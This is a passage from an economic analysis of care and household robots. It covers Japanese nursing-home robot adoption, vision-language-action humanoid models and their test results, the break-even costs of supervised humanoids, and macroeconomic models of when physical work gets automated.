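Nursing homes also have a severe shortage of workers. Care work has about twice as many job offers per applicant as the average Japanese occupation. Eggleston and colleagues cite a government estimate that Japan will be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040.

Despite this shortage, care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7% more than the average minimum wage of 902 yen. One likely reason is that the government sets the price of publicly insured care, so a home can't charge residents more to cover higher wages. With wages this low, a robot had to be cheap to pay for itself.

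Subsidies reduced what nursing homes paid for robots. The government began subsidising the development of care robots in 2013, and in 2015 it started giving prefectures, Japan's regional governments, funds they could use to help nursing homes buy them. In 2017 a typical subsidy covered half the cost of a robot, up to 100,000 yen, or about $1,000. The cap favoured simple devices, since a home would get back half the price of a 200,000-yen device but only a tenth of the price of a million-yen machine. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures offered subsidies.

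Japan's economy ministry counts a machine as a robot if it senses something, makes a decision and takes a physical action in response. In practice the category is broad, and the most common care robot is a monitor that detects when a resident has left the bed or fallen. This is what nursing homes had in 2017:

| Type of robot | Purpose | Share of homes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Alerts staff when a resident gets up, falls or needs help | 14.9% |
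| Transfer aid | Helps staff lift residents, for example from bed to wheelchair | 7.7% |
| Mobility | Helps residents move about, use the toilet or bathe | 5.3% |
| Communication | Provides comfort and interaction | 2.8% |
| Any robot | | 26.0% |

Some homes had more than one type. A year earlier, 17.6% of homes had reported using any robot. The transfer aids included wearable devices that support a carer's body and separate lifting machines.

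### Effects on carers and residents

Eggleston and colleagues used a national survey of 857 nursing homes, which averaged 42 care workers and 8 nurses each. Homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff than other homes, after allowing for differences such as size and how much care residents needed. This does not show that robots led to hiring, because well-run homes may be better at both buying equipment and recruiting people. If homes instead bought robots because they couldn't find staff, the comparison could understate the effect of robots on staffing.

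The researchers used differences in subsidies to isolate the effect of the robots. Prefectures planned to subsidise anywhere from no robots to more than one per nursing home. Suppose homes in two prefectures have equal trouble finding carers, but only one prefecture plans to subsidise robots. More homes there will buy them, for reasons unrelated to how well each home is run. If those homes also end up with more staff, the robots are a likely cause.

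This method would fail if prefectures with subsidies differed from those without in some other way that affected staffing. Eggleston and colleagues found that the two groups had similar labour markets, and they accounted for other grants that prefectures gave nursing homes to recruit workers.

On this comparison, having a robot increased the number of care workers by 28% and the number of nurses by 39%. All of the increase was in non-regular staff, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. Homes averaged about 12 non-regular care workers, and robots roughly doubled that number. The change in regular staff was not statistically significant.

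Twelve extra carers is a surprisingly large effect for robots that were often bed monitors. The survey counted people rather than hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two half-time ones would appear to have added staff. Robots also had no significant effect on revenue growth, and a home with fixed prices and few empty beds would struggle to pay for a quarter more labour. The study is therefore stronger evidence that robots did not reduce the number of jobs than that they increased the hours of paid work.

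Robots also seem to have helped homes keep their staff. About a third of homes said retention was a problem, and having a robot made a home less likely to say so. Turnover among care workers was also lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The effect on pay is less certain. In the 2021 version of the study, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka reported that robots reduced the monthly wages of regular nurses, and suggested that the nurses' work had become less of a burden. The abstract of the 2026 version no longer mentions this result. If the result is right, nurses may have worked fewer night shifts or less overtime, or employers may have paid them less because the job was easier.

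Managers are more enthusiastic about the robots than staff are. In a January 2020 survey of more than 700 managers, 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieved workers' mental stress. In a separate government survey of workers who had used these robots, 42% said the robots reduced the psychological burden, and 32% said they reduced visits to residents' rooms.

In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025) found a similar pattern for jobs in later data that followed homes from 2020 to 2022. Homes that adopted robots had higher employment and better retention, especially among non-regular carers and in homes that used monitoring robots. As robots did more of certain tasks, carers put more effort into "human touch" work. Residents had fewer pressure ulcers, and staff restrained them less often. But homes with mobility robots had more falls, which Lee and colleagues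 think may happen because frail residents try to move around more. All these results are correlations, so good management could explain part of the improvement.

### James Wright's care home

The anthropologist James Wright reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), based on seven months in a care home with 37 care staff and 80 residents. In Wright and Danely's *Relatives and Robots*, Wright says the home tried out a lifting robot called Hug, a robot seal called Paro and a humanoid called Pepper, and that the attempt failed.

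Carers had to move each robot into place, start it up, explain it to residents repeatedly, monitor it during use, then clean it and put it away, Wright writes in a passage quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*. In a separate article on the same home, Wright concluded that the robots had added tasks, made parts of the job less skilled and raised costs. Wright also interviewed managers and staff at several other homes that had bought robots, and found that most of the robots had fallen out of use within a few months.

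Wright's findings and the surveys can both be right, partly because they mostly cover different machines. More than half of the homes with robots in 2017 had monitors, which stay near the bed and can save a carer a walk down the corridor at night. None of the three robots Wright watched did that job.

A robot can also make carers more likely to stay in the job even if it takes up more of their time. Suppose two carers can lift a resident out of bed in two minutes, using four minutes of labour in total. With a lifting robot, one carer can do it alone in six minutes, including fetching the machine and putting it back. Each lift takes two more minutes of labour, but nobody strains their back. The extra work would be obvious immediately, while a drop in resignations might only become noticeable a year later. On a busy morning, though, carers might skip the robot and lift the resident themselves.

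The increase in staff is also consistent with Wright's account, because a home where robots create extra tasks may need more people to do them. Eggleston and colleagues treat higher nurse staffing as a possible sign of better care, but it could also be part of the higher cost that Wright describes. The 2017 survey recorded whether a home had adopted a robot but not how often anyone used it, so some of the robots it counted may have been in storage.

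Management probably matters too. Homes with a human resources manager were more likely to have robots in 2017, and Eggleston and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tosaka, Funada and Goto that found a similar link in newer data. These homes may be better at training staff and changing routines to suit a new machine.

### What the shortage achieved

Labour shortages and subsidies led Japanese nursing homes to adopt monitors and some lifting aids, which seem to have helped retain carers rather than replace them. The shortages and subsidies did not produce a robot that can bathe or dress a resident, just as labour shortages alone did not mechanise the American lettuce harvest.

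Japan still spends very little on care robots. WIRED cites an estimate that the market has doubled since 2021, to about $30 million. That would pay roughly 2,000 full-time carers at 2017 wages, while the expected shortage is 570,000 carers.

Japan has also turned to migrants, introducing a new visa for care workers and others in 2019. Wright suggests that robots could make it easier to employ migrant carers by reducing language and cultural barriers, but that this could also make care work less secure and less valued. Nursing homes with robots were more likely to have hired migrants in 2017, but Eggleston and colleagues found no sign that the robots had caused this.

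If office AI pushed many Japanese clerks into care work, the minimum wage would keep carers' pay from falling far, so nursing homes' own reasons for buying robots might hardly change. The government would have less reason to pay half the price of each robot. But clerks who can't lift residents by hand might manage with a lifting robot, so homes that hired them could need more of these robots.

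## Humanoid and household robots

Driverless taxis and bed monitors each do one job, but a hotel cleaner strips beds, scrubs sinks, empties bins and picks up guests' socks. A care aide does much of the same work and also helps clients out of bed. To automate most of this work, companies would need general-purpose robots that can switch between tasks without an engineer reprogramming them each time. Several companies now sell humanoids for this purpose, with two arms and roughly a person's shape, though some roll on wheels instead of walking.

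### From a picture to a movement

Most leading robot laboratories start with a vision-language model, a language model that can also interpret images. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe one such design from April 2026. They work at Physical Intelligence, a company that develops software to control many kinds of robot. They built the model in stages:

1. They took Gemma 3, a small vision-language model that Google had already trained on images and text. A model like this can pick out a mug in a photograph and interpret an instruction to put it in the sink.
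2. They collected recordings of robots at work, many of them with a person controlling the robot. Each recording contains camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the movements that followed.
3. People labelled the recordings with what the robot was doing, how well it did it on a scale of 1 to 5, and where it made mistakes. With these labels, the company could train on failures as well as successes, and then ask the finished model for work of quality 5.
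4. They added a smaller network, called an action expert, which turns the vision-language model's internal signals into motor commands.

Training adjusts the combined model to make the recorded movements as probable as possible:

maximise the average of log π(next movements | recent images and joint positions, instruction)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the movements that came next. In use, the model receives a camera picture and an instruction such as "open the fridge door", and produces a short run of motor commands. The robot carries out some of them, then the cycle repeats with new pictures, so the robot can correct small errors. Another model breaks "clean the kitchen" into steps like opening the fridge, and an image generator draws what the scene should look like a moment later.

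This kind of system is called a vision-language-action model. About four fifths of π0.7's main network came from Gemma.

### What language models contribute

Physical Intelligence reused Gemma, which Google developed as a general-purpose model. None of the earlier cases shows the technology channel from office AI to robots so directly. Companies improve such models partly because offices pay for AI, and robot makers get much of the benefit for free. But the link comes from the money and research that go into office AI, so it would exist even if no clerk had lost a job.

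Language models help most when a robot has to work out what to do. Ai and colleagues talked a robot step by step through a new task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. They could then use those instructions to train the planning part of the system, so that the robot could do the task without a coach. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed robot abilities in early 2026, reports that the humanoid maker Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help the robots track their progress.

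General-purpose AI can now also control robot arms directly. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 901 paired tests in which a general-purpose model (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Grok 4.7) and a specialised robot model tried the same task on the same robot. Although the general-purpose models are sold mainly for office work and programming, they got further in 394 tests. The robot models got further in 265, and 242 were ties.

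But neither kind of model was reliable, and the same is true in simulation. Claude Fable 5.2 did best of the 13 systems in *WorldLeague* (2026) but completed only 13 of 60 robot tasks.

Success rates are also hard to interpret because, as Chen (2026) argues in *Position*, they can't separate better understanding of instructions from better physical control. If an upgraded robot puts the right mug in the sink more often, it may have become better at choosing the mug but no better at holding it. Further progress in language models could therefore raise test scores for a while and then stop helping, because text contains little information about physical control, such as how hard to pull on a fitted sheet. Language models also don't supply motors or batteries, though AI systems might help engineers design them.

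### The shortage of movement data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots face a "100,000-year data gap". A person would need roughly that long to read all the text used to train a large language model, and nobody has a comparable amount of data on robot movements. Goldberg proposed using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough for customers to pay for them, then collecting data while the robots work.

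Companies have begun to close the gap. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) cites a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that was trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings. But 100,000 hours is only about 11 years, so by Goldberg's measure the gap is still almost 9,000-fold.

Money could close much of the data gap. Recording 100,000 years of movement, or 876 million hours, would take about 440,000 people working full-time for a year. At $20 an hour, their wages would total about $17.5 billion, roughly a third of Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. The robots would cost extra. An investor would first need to believe that the data would produce a useful robot, and nobody knows how much data is enough. It may be far less than 100,000 years, since robots start with what a vision-language model has already learned.

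### Touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot vacuum maker iRobot, argued in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that robots can't learn skilled handwork from video because video leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. The π0.7 design has this weakness because it takes in camera images and joint positions but no touch data.

Even so, robots without much sense of touch have learned more than Brooks's argument would suggest. These are some of the results in Epoch AI's review, mostly from the companies' own tests:

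| Task | Company | Success | Speed compared with a person | Unfamiliar places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Physical Intelligence | 95% | About a fifth, for simple items | Folded 50 new items in a new home |
| Folding jeans | Physical Intelligence | 75% | A tenth or less | – |
| Folding napkins for 24 hours | Dyna Robotics | 99.4% | About 60% | Folded in an office lobby and a car park |
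| Tidying a bedroom and making the bed | Physical Intelligence | Often fails at the first try | Slow | Homes outside the training data |
| Loading a dishwasher | Figure | – | About 60% | None shown |

π0.7 went further. Ai and colleagues report that it could fold laundry, peel vegetables and use an espresso machine without extra training for each task. It also folded T-shirts with a robot that had never been trained on laundry, about as well as expert operators did when they first tried to control the same robot.

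Brooks's point holds up better for precise work. Physical Intelligence's robots can turn a key in a lock at about a fifth of human speed, but they succeeded only about 52% of the time across the set of difficult tasks that included the key. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm that adjusts its grip to handle both books and bags of sweets, works at close to human speed, but it is fixed in place in an area without people. Lifting a frail client depends on controlling force much more than folding a napkin does, so limits in robots' sense of touch are likely to delay care robots longer than laundry robots.

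### Unfamiliar places

Results are much worse outside the companies' own demonstrations. RoboColosseum's main test ran in September and October 2026 at 124 sites, including offices, homes, food courts and factories. At each site, an evaluator made up a task using whatever objects were there, and the models attempted it without practice.

No system completed more than 13% of its tasks in any of six categories, such as placing objects, opening and closing things, and handling cloth. The overall success rate was 30.7% on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10.

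Robot arms did much better when models were trained on the specific task. In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues gave each specialised robot model 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded on the same robot and at the same site as the test. The best models averaged between 82% and 94% on three types of robot arm. No model completed any of the five tasks on a humanoid even once. The tests included Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 but not π0.7, so the newest models might do better.

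These results explain how a company can truthfully report 95% success while a customer's robot fails most of the time. They also suggest that robots will clean hotels before homes. A hotel chain with 5,000 nearly identical rooms can record 100 demonstrations of making its standard bed and use them in every room, but a robot doing a care aide's job would encounter a different bed and kitchen, and perhaps a dog, in each client's home.

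### Thousands of repetitions

A robot that does each action well can still fail at the job. If cleaning a room takes N actions and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of finishing without a mistake is:

p^N

If a hotel room takes 100 actions, a robot with Dyna's 99.4% success rate per action would finish 55% of rooms without a mistake, so 45 rooms in a 100-room hotel would need attention. At 99.9%, about 10 would. These figures assume that failures are independent and that the robot can't recover from them. In practice, robots often succeed when they try again, so fewer rooms would need attention, but each retry takes time.

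Some robot mistakes are dangerous. Brooks advised people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, because it uses a lot of energy to keep its balance and could hurt someone if it fell. RoboColosseum's evaluators stopped two sets of trials early for safety, one of them after a single attempt, even though those robots were arms that couldn't fall over. Designers can reduce the risk with wheels or soft, light bodies, but a robot doing an aide's job would still have to hold people who bruise easily.

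Batteries limit how long humanoids can work. Merritt (2026) reports that Neo, a soft-bodied household humanoid that 1X offers for $20,000 or $499 a month, runs for four hours on a charge. Some newer humanoids have batteries that staff can swap without switching the robot off. Epoch AI found that wheeled robots run for 10 to 20 hours. There is little public evidence on repairs or on how long humanoids last in daily use, which makes it hard to judge whether to buy one.

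### Who is buying humanoids

Humanoid shipments are growing fast, but most of the robots are not doing a job that a person used to do. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, compared with about 18,500 in all of 2025, according to Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*. The average price was about $29,600. IDC estimates that 30% went into real-world work. Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, reached almost the opposite conclusion, with more than 70% going to industrial and commercial uses, in figures that TechNode reports. A third estimate, from Counterpoint Research (2026), gives more detail:

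| Firm | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | 30% real-world work; 70% research labs, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | Over 60% entertainment, research and data collection; 19% service and guidance; 13% manufacturing; 5% warehouses and logistics |
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | Over 70% industrial and commercial |

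The firms probably disagree mainly about what counts as commercial. If a shopping centre rents a robot to dance for customers, the robot earns money and could count as commercial, but Counterpoint would class it as entertainment. Counterpoint's three categories of ordinary work add up to 37%, not far from IDC's 30%. Tour guides might account for some of the difference, because IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) groups them with performances and education. Smart Analytics Global must be including many robots that the other two firms count as entertainment, research or data collection to get above 70%.

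The totals differ mostly because of two Chinese manufacturers, AgiBot and Unitree. Counterpoint counts about 9,700 robots from AgiBot and more than 7,000 from Unitree, while the lower count includes about 8,400 and 5,900. The two counts may differ in which small or wheeled models they include.

According to Counterpoint, about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months, and about 4,200 went into service and guidance, which includes staffing unmanned pharmacies and greeting visitors. These numbers are tiny compared with America's 4.68 million care aides. But the robots in data-collection centres also matter, because they record the movements needed to train future models.

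### Moving totes and loading car parts

Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, moves plastic storage totes at the logistics company GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia. Sellers reports that it has moved more than 100,000 of them. A person who moved two totes a minute would need about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work, to move 100,000. At another customer, the parts maker Schaeffler, Digit moved about 25,000 totes with roughly 98% accuracy. If that means 2% went wrong, someone had to deal with about 500 totes.

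Agility charges about $500,000 for a trial of its robot in a customer's own building, enough to pay a $20-an-hour worker for 12 years.

At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, Figure's humanoid robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months, or about 270 a day. They helped build more than 30,000 cars before Figure retired them. BMW said the trial showed that humanoids could operate in an existing car plant, and it is now testing another company's humanoid in Germany.

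Both jobs are more like the work of older factory robots than a cleaner's work, because each involves one task in one controlled area with standard boxes or parts. The research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to use humanoids in full production in factories or supply chains through 2028, and thinks wheeled robots built for one purpose will do better in busy warehouses for now.

Tesla's plans are far more ambitious. It began building its Optimus humanoid on a production line in Fremont, California, in the last quarter of 2026. On October 21, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week, about 20 times the global production rate in the first half of 2026. Musk thinks other companies will be able to buy Optimus from about the end of 2027, at first for factory work and dangerous, repetitive or continuous jobs.

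His failed prediction of a million robotaxis in 2020 is a good reason to doubt the date. Even if Tesla meets it, hotels and care homes are unlikely to be the first customers.

### Home cleaning for €26 an hour

Some households in California can already hire a humanoid cleaner. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, began offering the service in late July 2026 for $30 an hour, or about €26 (Euronews, *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home*, 2026). CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) reports that each robot costs $50,000 to make and that the pilot is open to 1,000 households. By December, Tau had extended the service to Los Angeles.

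The robots vacuum, wipe counters, empty bins and clear light clutter. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* lists tasks they don't do, including outdoor work, climbing ladders and handling medication. An adult must stay home for the whole visit, so the customer saves effort but isn't free to go out.

One trained operator watches the robot's camera feed and works with the AI for the entire visit, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reports that the operator decides when the robot can do a task on its own and when to take over. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, says that current AI can't fully control a humanoid by itself.

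Goldberg told ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that he would be very surprised if the robots could do anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house. However, *Gianna Capezio Rents $30 Humanoid Robot for Cleaning Service* (Reed, 2026) describes a one-hour visit in August in which a robot made the bed, cleaned the bathroom and vacuumed. Capezio, the customer, thought it was slower than a person might have been, but didn't redo any of the work.

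The visit suggests that the robot's body is good enough for basic cleaning, although one satisfied customer is weak evidence of quality. A person controlled the robot, so the visit did not test the AI. The operator got the bathroom clean while relying largely on cameras, so software may be a bigger obstacle to this sort of work than the lack of touch.

Tau's price doesn't show that robots are cheaper than cleaners. Maxam reports that Tau usually sends two robots, each with its own operator. If the customer pays $30 an hour for both, Tau takes in $15 for each hour of an operator's time. That is less than San Francisco's minimum wage, and Tau still has to pay for the robots and the minivan that brings them. Operators could work somewhere with lower wages, but Tau is probably losing money on each visit.

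Customers also supply training data. Tau records every visit and uses the video to train its models. Its policy says that recording "is why the service is priced the way it is", as The Gadgeteer (2026) reports. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks that Gizmodo quotes, that the company can't improve Neo without its customers' data. This is close to Goldberg's remedy, except that the robots are collecting data before they are useful enough to cover their costs.

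Progress this way will be slow at first. Tau had eight robots when it launched, most of them for development. Even if all eight cleaned 40 hours a week, they would record fewer than 17,000 hours a year, a sixth of what Xiaomi already has.

In China, the household services platform 58.com sends a wheeled robot along with a human cleaner and charges 149 yuan ($22) for three hours. AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China’s living rooms* (2026) describes such services as largely a way for companies to gather data. Lin Meiqiong, a 56-year-old cleaner in Beijing, told AFP that the robot had reduced her workload "a bit".

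Weave Robotics' laundry-folding robot, Isaac 0, takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold a load and sometimes needs a remote operator for difficult garments, according to New Atlas.

These services have probably not taken much work from cleaners. Koch says many of Tau's first customers didn't have a cleaner or rarely hired one.

### When a humanoid would pay

A humanoid's speed, working hours and need for supervision all affect whether it meets the break-even condition. Let t be the hours it works in a year, and v its speed as a fraction of a person's. It then saves v × t hours of labour. If each operator costs o an hour and watches n robots, supervision costs o × t ÷ n a year. The condition becomes:

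P ÷ L + r × P + M < t × (w × v − o ÷ n)

The left side is the cost of owning the robot. The bracket on the right is what the robot saves per hour after subtracting its share of the cost of an operator.

Take a $30,000 humanoid, close to the average price, that lasts four years and needs $5,000 of maintenance a year. With interest at 5%, owning it costs $14,000 a year. Cleaners and operators both cost $20 an hour:

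| Speed | Hours a year | Robots per operator | Wages saved | Supervision | Yearly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,000 | 1 | $10,000 | $40,000 | −$44,000 |
| 25% | 2,000 | 10 | $10,000 | $4,000 | −$8,000 |
| 25% | 6,000 | 10 | $30,000 | $12,000 | +$4,000 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 10 | $20,000 | $4,000 | +$2,000 |
| 50% | 6,000 | 10 | $60,000 | $12,000 | +$34,000 |
| 50% | 6,000 | 1 | $60,000 | $120,000 | −$74,000 |

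With one operator per robot, a humanoid that works more slowly than a person loses money even if the robot is free, and running it for longer hours increases the loss. At a quarter of human speed, each operator has to watch more than four robots before they save any money. Waymo has about 43 cars per remote assistant, but its cars send help requests only about once every 200 miles.

Epoch AI argues that a robot's slowness matters less than it seems because it can work 20 hours a day. This holds for laundry, which can run overnight, but hotel rooms are usually empty only between late morning and mid-afternoon. A robot that cleans them for four hours a day works 1,460 hours a year, and at half human speed with ten robots per operator, it loses about $2,300. The hotel would need to give it other work, such as folding towels at night.

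The annual cost also depends on how long the robot stays in use. If newer models made it obsolete after 11 months, which is how long Figure's robots worked at BMW, the purchase price alone would come to almost $33,000 a year. Frequent improvements give hotels a reason to rent robots or wait to buy them.

Better AI would mostly affect how fast robots work and how much supervision they need, but it could also make them cheaper to introduce. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began letting other companies train its latest models on their own data and use them on their own robots. A hotel chain, for example, may now be able to test whether a robot can make its beds without paying a robot maker half a million dollars.

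A modest improvement in AI can offset the effect of a fairly large fall in wages. In the table's fourth row, cutting cleaners' pay by 10% eliminates the $2,000 gain, but having each operator watch 20 robots instead of 10 restores it. So even if former clerks push down cleaners' wages, robots could still spread on schedule as long as they need less help each year.

Remote operation also creates cleaning jobs that people can do at a desk. A payroll clerk with a bad back could do one, and so could someone in a country with much lower wages. But at half human speed, with one operator per robot and 2,000 hours of work a year, the humanoid would pay off only if operators cost less than $3 an hour.

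## Models and forecasts of which work is automated first

AI in offices could change wages, the price of robots and how much help robots need, so economists have modelled the whole economy to estimate the combined effect. Other researchers have scored occupations or polled experts to predict which jobs machines will take over first, and some of those predictions are now old enough to check.

### Office workers who move into physical work

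An AI researcher and an economist, Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, built the model that comes closest to the two-step expectation. They divide the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers anything people could do remotely, such as payroll. The physical sector covers work that someone has to do in person, including surgery and classroom teaching, so it is broader than physical service work. Total output, Y, combines physical output, P, with intelligence output, I:

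Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Kording and Marinescu set the weight τ, which reflects the importance of physical output, at 0.2. The exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). They choose an elasticity of 0.6, so ρ is about −0.67. At that value, neither kind of output can easily replace the other, just as a restaurant with a perfect recipe still needs a cook. Nobody has measured this elasticity directly, so they borrow an estimate of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with capital.

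Each sector has its own capital and workers:

P = [0.7 × K^ρ + 0.3 × W^ρ]^(1/ρ)

I = [a^0.45 × A^0.55 + (1 − a)^0.45 × N^0.55]^1.7

K is machines and buildings, W is physical workers, A is the amount of AI and N is intelligence workers. The letter a stands for the share of intelligence tasks that AI does. In this model, AI replaces intelligence workers fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.2, while machines replace physical workers poorly, with an elasticity of 0.6.

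Kording and Marinescu then raise a from zero to one while holding the amounts of AI and machinery fixed. As AI takes over more tasks, the remaining office workers crowd into the tasks that are left, so an extra office worker adds less output. Cheap intelligence also makes physical output relatively scarce. Workers therefore move into physical jobs until both sectors pay the same, for much the same reason that clerks become cleaners in Autor and Dorn's model.

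With the baseline numbers, that common wage is proportional to (Y ÷ W)^(5/3). Wages rise as long as total output grows faster, in percentage terms, than the number of physical workers. Solving the equations gives roughly these results, with output and wages set to 100 before any automation:

| Share of intelligence tasks done by AI | Workers in physical jobs | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 100 | 100 |
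| 25% | 56% | 370 | 133 |
| 50% | 71% | 463 | 131 |
| 75% | 84% | 528 | 124 |
| 90% | 92% | 560 | 116 |
| 100% | 100% | 578 | 107 |

At first, AI adds so much output that pay rises even as many clerks move into physical jobs. Later, AI adds less output and more workers share the same machines and buildings, so pay falls.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. Automating a quarter of office tasks would fall far short of quadrupling output in a real economy, and Kording and Marinescu picked two of the weights because they make wages rise and then fall. With a weight of 0.35 on physical output instead of 0.2, wages rise throughout.

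Wages also keep rising if the amount of AI grows fast enough. In another simulation, AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years while its quantity doubles every six months, growing 1,024-fold. With the baseline numbers, wages rise about sevenfold. This is within 4% of the maximum they could reach through more AI alone, because the physical sector's machines, buildings and workers are all fixed. When AI doubles only every two years, wages rise more slowly, and they fall only if people can easily replace physical goods and in-person services with virtual ones.

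None of these simulations can show whether robots come next, because they automate only intelligence tasks. Kording and Marinescu assume that employers can't profitably replace physical workers. They note that the average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, a fall of roughly 5% a year, while the price of using AI for a given task halves about every six months. The robot prices come from a 2021 analysis by the investment firm ARK, so the 2025 figure is a projection. If Goldman's estimate of a 40% yearly fall is closer to the truth, their assumption is much less safe.

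Physical service work is least safe from automation in the simulation with fast-growing AI. If wages rose sevenfold, a cleaner who now costs $20 an hour would cost $140, and almost any robot that could make a bed would pay for itself. Wages would then favour robots, but only because AI had made the economy so productive that physical workers became expensive. In the baseline simulation, wages first strengthen the case for robots and then weaken it. The model also leaves out the cost of changing jobs, including the retraining and long job searches that displaced office workers face.

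### When computers can do any job at a price

Other models don't treat physical work as a separate sector. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines master the simpler ones first. In their fastest scenario, machines can perform every task within five years. The model doesn't specify whether cleaning or accounting is more complex for a machine, so it doesn't predict which would be automated first. Korinek and Suh add that society might keep some "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, for people even when machines could do them.

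Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power. For each kind of work:

X = L + Q ÷ α

X is the amount of work done, L is the amount people do, Q is the computing power used for the work, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. If replacing an hour of payroll work takes 1,000 units of computing power, then 5,000 units replace five hours.

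Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which is everything else. Bottleneck work might include producing food and energy and delivering goods. Restrepo proves that, in this model, computers eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may keep doing some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay with people permanently. Restrepo's possible examples of supplementary work include hospitality, but also customer support and design, which people can do at a desk. So the model does not imply that all office work is automated before all physical work.

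Hotel cleaners might keep their jobs because the computing needed to replace them is worth more elsewhere. Suppose that replacing an hour of cleaning takes $25 of computing, and cleaners earn $20 an hour. The hotel keeps its cleaners, but their pay can't rise far above $25 because replacing them would then be cheaper. Their wages can stay below that limit permanently, because the price of computing in Restrepo's model settles above zero.

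If computing power is scarce, computers first take over the worker's tasks that need the least of it, and wages adjust gradually. This would fit the claim that office work is automated before physical service work, provided that making a bed takes more computing power than running a payroll. If computing power is plentiful and the difficulty is knowing how to automate a task, machines take over each task as soon as someone works out how, and the workers' pay can drop suddenly.

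Restrepo assumes that computers can control machines to do whatever physical work a job requires, which sets aside the current shortage of capable robots. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also doubt that computing power will keep growing as freely as Restrepo assumes. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although graphics chips kept improving for longer. They also cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that employing people would still make economic sense for decades, even if automation costs halved every year.

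Another of their examples was soon out of date. In October 2025, they noted that the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of applying unfamiliar rules, was 16%, while people averaged 62%. They suggested that overtaking people on tasks like this could take many orders of magnitude more computing. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

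*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is the cost of having people verify what AI does, not the cost of automation. For a service robot, the break-even condition includes this verification cost under supervision. If it stays high, cheap computing alone won't make the robot profitable.

### How long physical work might lag

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) extends Restrepo's model to distinguish cognitive from physical work. In Bara's example, replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10^14 computer operations, while an hour of physical work takes 10^21, or ten million times as many, and computing power grows by about 22% a year (a continuous growth rate of 0.2).

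Computers can take over a task once there is enough computing power to replace all the hours, H, that people could spend on it. If Q₀ is the computing power available today, they reach that point after t years, where:

Q₀ × e^(g × t) = α × H

H and Q₀ are the same for both kinds of work. Dividing the physical equation by the cognitive one therefore cancels them and leaves:

delay = ln(physical cost ÷ cognitive cost) ÷ g

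With Bara's numbers, the delay is ln(10,000,000) ÷ 0.2, or about 81 years. If computing power tripled every year, g would be about 1.1 and the delay about 15 years.

The delay is more believable than Bara's dates, which have computers taking over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. Those dates depend on a starting figure of 10^22 operations a year, but Bara estimates the world's AI computing capacity at 10^22 operations a second, about 30 million times as much. With that correction, computers would be able to take over the physical task in about six years, and would have taken over the cognitive task around 1950. Computers did not take over cognitive work then, so computing power was not the only thing missing.

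It is also uncertain how much more computing physical work needs than cognitive work. Bara cites estimates that controlling a robot takes between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second. At the low end, an hour of physical work would take only 36,000 times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work. This table shows the delay in years for different gaps and growth rates. Restrepo's figures imply that the world's computing power has grown at a rate of roughly 0.4 since 2007.

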